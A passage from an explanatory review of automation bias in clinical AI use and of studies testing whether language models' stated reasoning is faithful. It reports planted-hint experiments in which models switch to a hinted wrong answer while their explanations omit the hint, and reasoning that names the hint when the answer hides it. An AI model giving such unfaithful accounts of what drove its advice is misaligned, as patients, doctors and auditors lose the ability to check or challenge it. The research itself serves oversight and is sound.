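Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, although Marusich and colleagues had expected more persuasive reasons to make people less accurate. People who saw neutral reasons followed the AI significantly more often than those who saw only its prediction. Somewhat persuasive reasons led to a smaller increase that wasn't statistically significant, and people seem to have found the extremely persuasive ones less convincing.

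When a model is right 70% of the time, following it more often should normally raise accuracy. It didn't here, apparently because much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions. That finding comes from an unplanned analysis, so it needs repeating. If it holds up, the neutral reasons made people worse at telling when the AI was wrong, even though the reasons weren't written to persuade.

### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

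People might still learn to override a bad model by seeing what happens when they follow it. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with 223 physicians in two experiments. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, for everyone.

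In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The 105 physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated the drug's effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, giving 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating was 50 for both, so the label mainly led them to overrate the drug for the "highly sensitive" patients.

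Their own decisions made the false labels look true. At those treatment rates, the share of "highly sensitive" patients who recovered would be

0.89 × 70% + 0.11 × 20% ≈ 65%,

and the same calculation for the others gives about 48%. A physician who compared recoveries between the two groups would see the pattern that the AI had predicted. To discover the mistake, she would have had to compare only treated patients with treated patients. The pneumonia records misled researchers in a similar way, because doctors had treated asthma patients differently from everyone else.

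The drug had no effect in the second experiment, where 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 physicians still treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated the drug's effectiveness at about 68 and 47, respectively, when the correct rating was zero. At a 78% treatment rate, a typical physician left only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to learn much about how such patients fared without the drug.

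The AI in these experiments gave only labels, so people can trust an AI too much even when it offers no fluent reasons. The physicians were also in an unusual position, because the disease was invented, which made their training of little use, and nobody had told them whether the AI had been tested. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to it may have been sensible at first, but that is a weaker defence of what the physicians believed at the end, when each had seen 60 outcomes.

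### Planting a hint to test the stated reasons

A doctor who uses written reasons to decide whether to override needs those reasons to reflect what drove the answer. A language model's answer comes from billions of calculations that nobody can read directly, so researchers usually test the reasons from the outside:

1. They ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. They ask again, adding a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a note that a professor prefers option B.
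3. If the answer changes to B, they check whether the stated reasoning mentions the hint.

Apart from some random variation in the answers, only the hint has changed, so the hint must have caused the model to switch to B. Reasoning that supports B with medical facts but leaves out the hint is therefore unfaithful, even if it sounds sensible.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on three commercial models from 2025, using 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Without hints, the models got 86% to 92% right. When the researchers added a hint saying that a particular wrong option was correct, ChatGPT-5 chose it 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of the cases, while the other two models' almost never did.

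Models trained to follow instructions might reasonably treat such a blunt hint as reliable, but a reader still needs to know that the answer came from it. Suppose an insurer's software includes a target discharge date in the file it gives a language model. If the date influences the recommendation but the explanation mentions only the patient's progress in therapy, neither the patient's family nor a reviewing doctor would know to challenge the date.

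A model's private reasoning may be more informative than the explanation people see. Many newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, and users often see only the answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which 12 openly available models had followed a misleading hint. In 55% of cases, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. In 32% they appeared in both, and in 12% they appeared in neither. In the most extreme model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, such words appeared in the reasoning in 93% of cases but in none of the 819 answers.

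Models differ widely in how often their reasoning acknowledges a hint that drove their answer. In a companion paper, *Lie to Me* (2026), Young found that the rate ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. In the other paper, however, when DeepSeek's reasoning mentioned a hint, its answer left the hint out 92.5% of the time. An auditor with access to the reasoning could often discover what had influenced DeepSeek's advice, but a patient reading only the answer rarely could.

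The exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern. Young searched for words such as "pattern" and "source," which can appear without referring to the hint, and the search could miss paraphrases. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 13 percentage points apart.

Unfaithful reasoning also appears without planted hints, which are artificial. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which a model may answer yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" The model's argument for at least one of these answers must be wrong, and a person who saw only that argument would have no reason to suspect it.

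Errors in a model's stated reasoning can also lead a careful reader to reject a correct answer. In an example from *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), a model gives the long side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, then uses 13 in the next step without mentioning the correction, and its answer is right.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research finding that a model's stated reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. A hint that supplies the answer removes that need. A doctor might therefore have more reason to trust the working behind a long dosage calculation than the reasons given for a familiar diagnosis, which the model could produce without reasoning through it.

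Training may also help. *CRoS* (2026) presents a method meant to make a model's reasoning more faithful. In its examples, a model trained this way still switches from the right answer to the hinted one, but the hint now appears in its written reasoning. The advice is no better, but a person who reads the reasoning has a good reason to override it.

### Removing a reason to see whether it mattered

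Some researchers test explanations by deleting the evidence a model cites and asking the question again. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) had six models answer 150 medical exam questions and name the clinical facts behind each answer. Removing a named fact from the question changed the answer only 23% of the time. When Afolabi and colleagues blacked out the parts of the question that each reasoning step relied on, the answer changed about 10% of the time.

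Bolla and colleagues conclude that most of the cited facts weren't needed for the answer. That is true in a narrow sense, but it doesn't show the explanations were unfaithful. If a patient has a fever, a cough and an X-ray that clearly shows pneumonia, a doctor may honestly cite all three even though they would reach the same diagnosis without the cough. The more evidence there is for an answer, the less any one piece matters. This could explain why removing a fact changed wrong answers nearly twice as often as right ones, which Bolla and colleagues treat as a paradox.

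A second problem with the test is that the six models also changed their answers, about 22% of the time on average, when the researchers reworded the questions without changing their medical content. Removing a supposedly important fact changed the answers about as often. Some of the changes that counted as evidence of a faithful explanation may therefore have been ordinary instability in the models' answers.

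The hint test is more convincing because it identifies something that did affect the answer. But *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that the study by Afolabi and colleagues was small and used only multiple-choice questions. The review found no clinical study that compared a model's stated reasoning with its internal calculations. Hospitals that want to use written reasons as a safeguard have little evidence about how faithful those reasons are in ordinary patient notes.

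### Making a judgment before seeing the advice

If people trust fluent reasons too readily, one remedy is to have them record their own judgment before they see the AI's. Xu and colleagues recommend this for clinicians, and they tested it in their dermatology study by randomly assigning people to judge each photograph before or after seeing the AI's answer.

The results offer only modest support. The order made no significant difference to the accuracy of laypeople's or physicians' final decisions, which they all made after seeing the AI's advice. Among laypeople, seeing the AI first raised the share who were fully deferential by about eight percentage points on average, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. The largest increase among physicians was 19 points, for those who saw written reasons. But the 153 physicians were split into eight groups of about 19 people, so that increase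 amounts to three or four physicians.

People who judged first made their final decision with the AI's answer on the screen, while those who saw the answer first decided after it had disappeared, which gave them a chance to reconsider. A hospital that showed the AI's advice first would probably leave it on the screen, so the experiment may understate the benefit of judging first.

Judging first may also have a drawback. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software whose suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when they saw them before forming a hypothesis, but did little afterwards. A doctor who has settled on a diagnosis may be reluctant to give it up. This matters most when the AI is more accurate than she is, as it was in both the dermatology and radiology experiments.

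*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* suggests that doctors can commit to a diagnosis and still change their minds. Clinicians diagnosed images of the ear, saw an AI's recommendation and then gave a final answer. They disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments and switched to its diagnosis in 395 of those, nearly always correctly. Across all the assessments, they corrected 384 of their initial errors and turned 46 right answers into wrong ones. The study had no group that saw the AI's recommendation first, so it can't show whether the order helped.

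The clinicians were much less successful when they rejected the AI's recommendation. They did so 104 times, and their final diagnosis was right in 33 of those cases. Professors were right in 11 of 26, senior residents in 14 of 30 and junior residents in 8 of 48. Both the clinician and the AI can be wrong when there are several possible diagnoses, so these figures don't prove that accepting the AI's answer would always have been better. They do suggest that the junior residents should have been slower to reject it.

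That count was possible because the clinicians recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer as well as a final one. A hospital that asks for a judgment beforehand can compare it with the AI's advice, the final decision and the eventual diagnosis, and so learn which clinicians tend to be right when they disagree with the AI. Meehl wanted this kind of record for clinicians who said their patient was an exception. It would be useful even if judging first did not reduce automation bias.

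The remedy also requires people to have some basis for a judgment. The physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues knew nothing about the invented disease, so an initial opinion would have been a guess. A patient reading a chatbot's account of her mole is in much the same position. She could write down her own opinion first, but judging by the dermatology study, it would be wrong about three times in ten, and she would have no better way of checking the chatbot's reasons.
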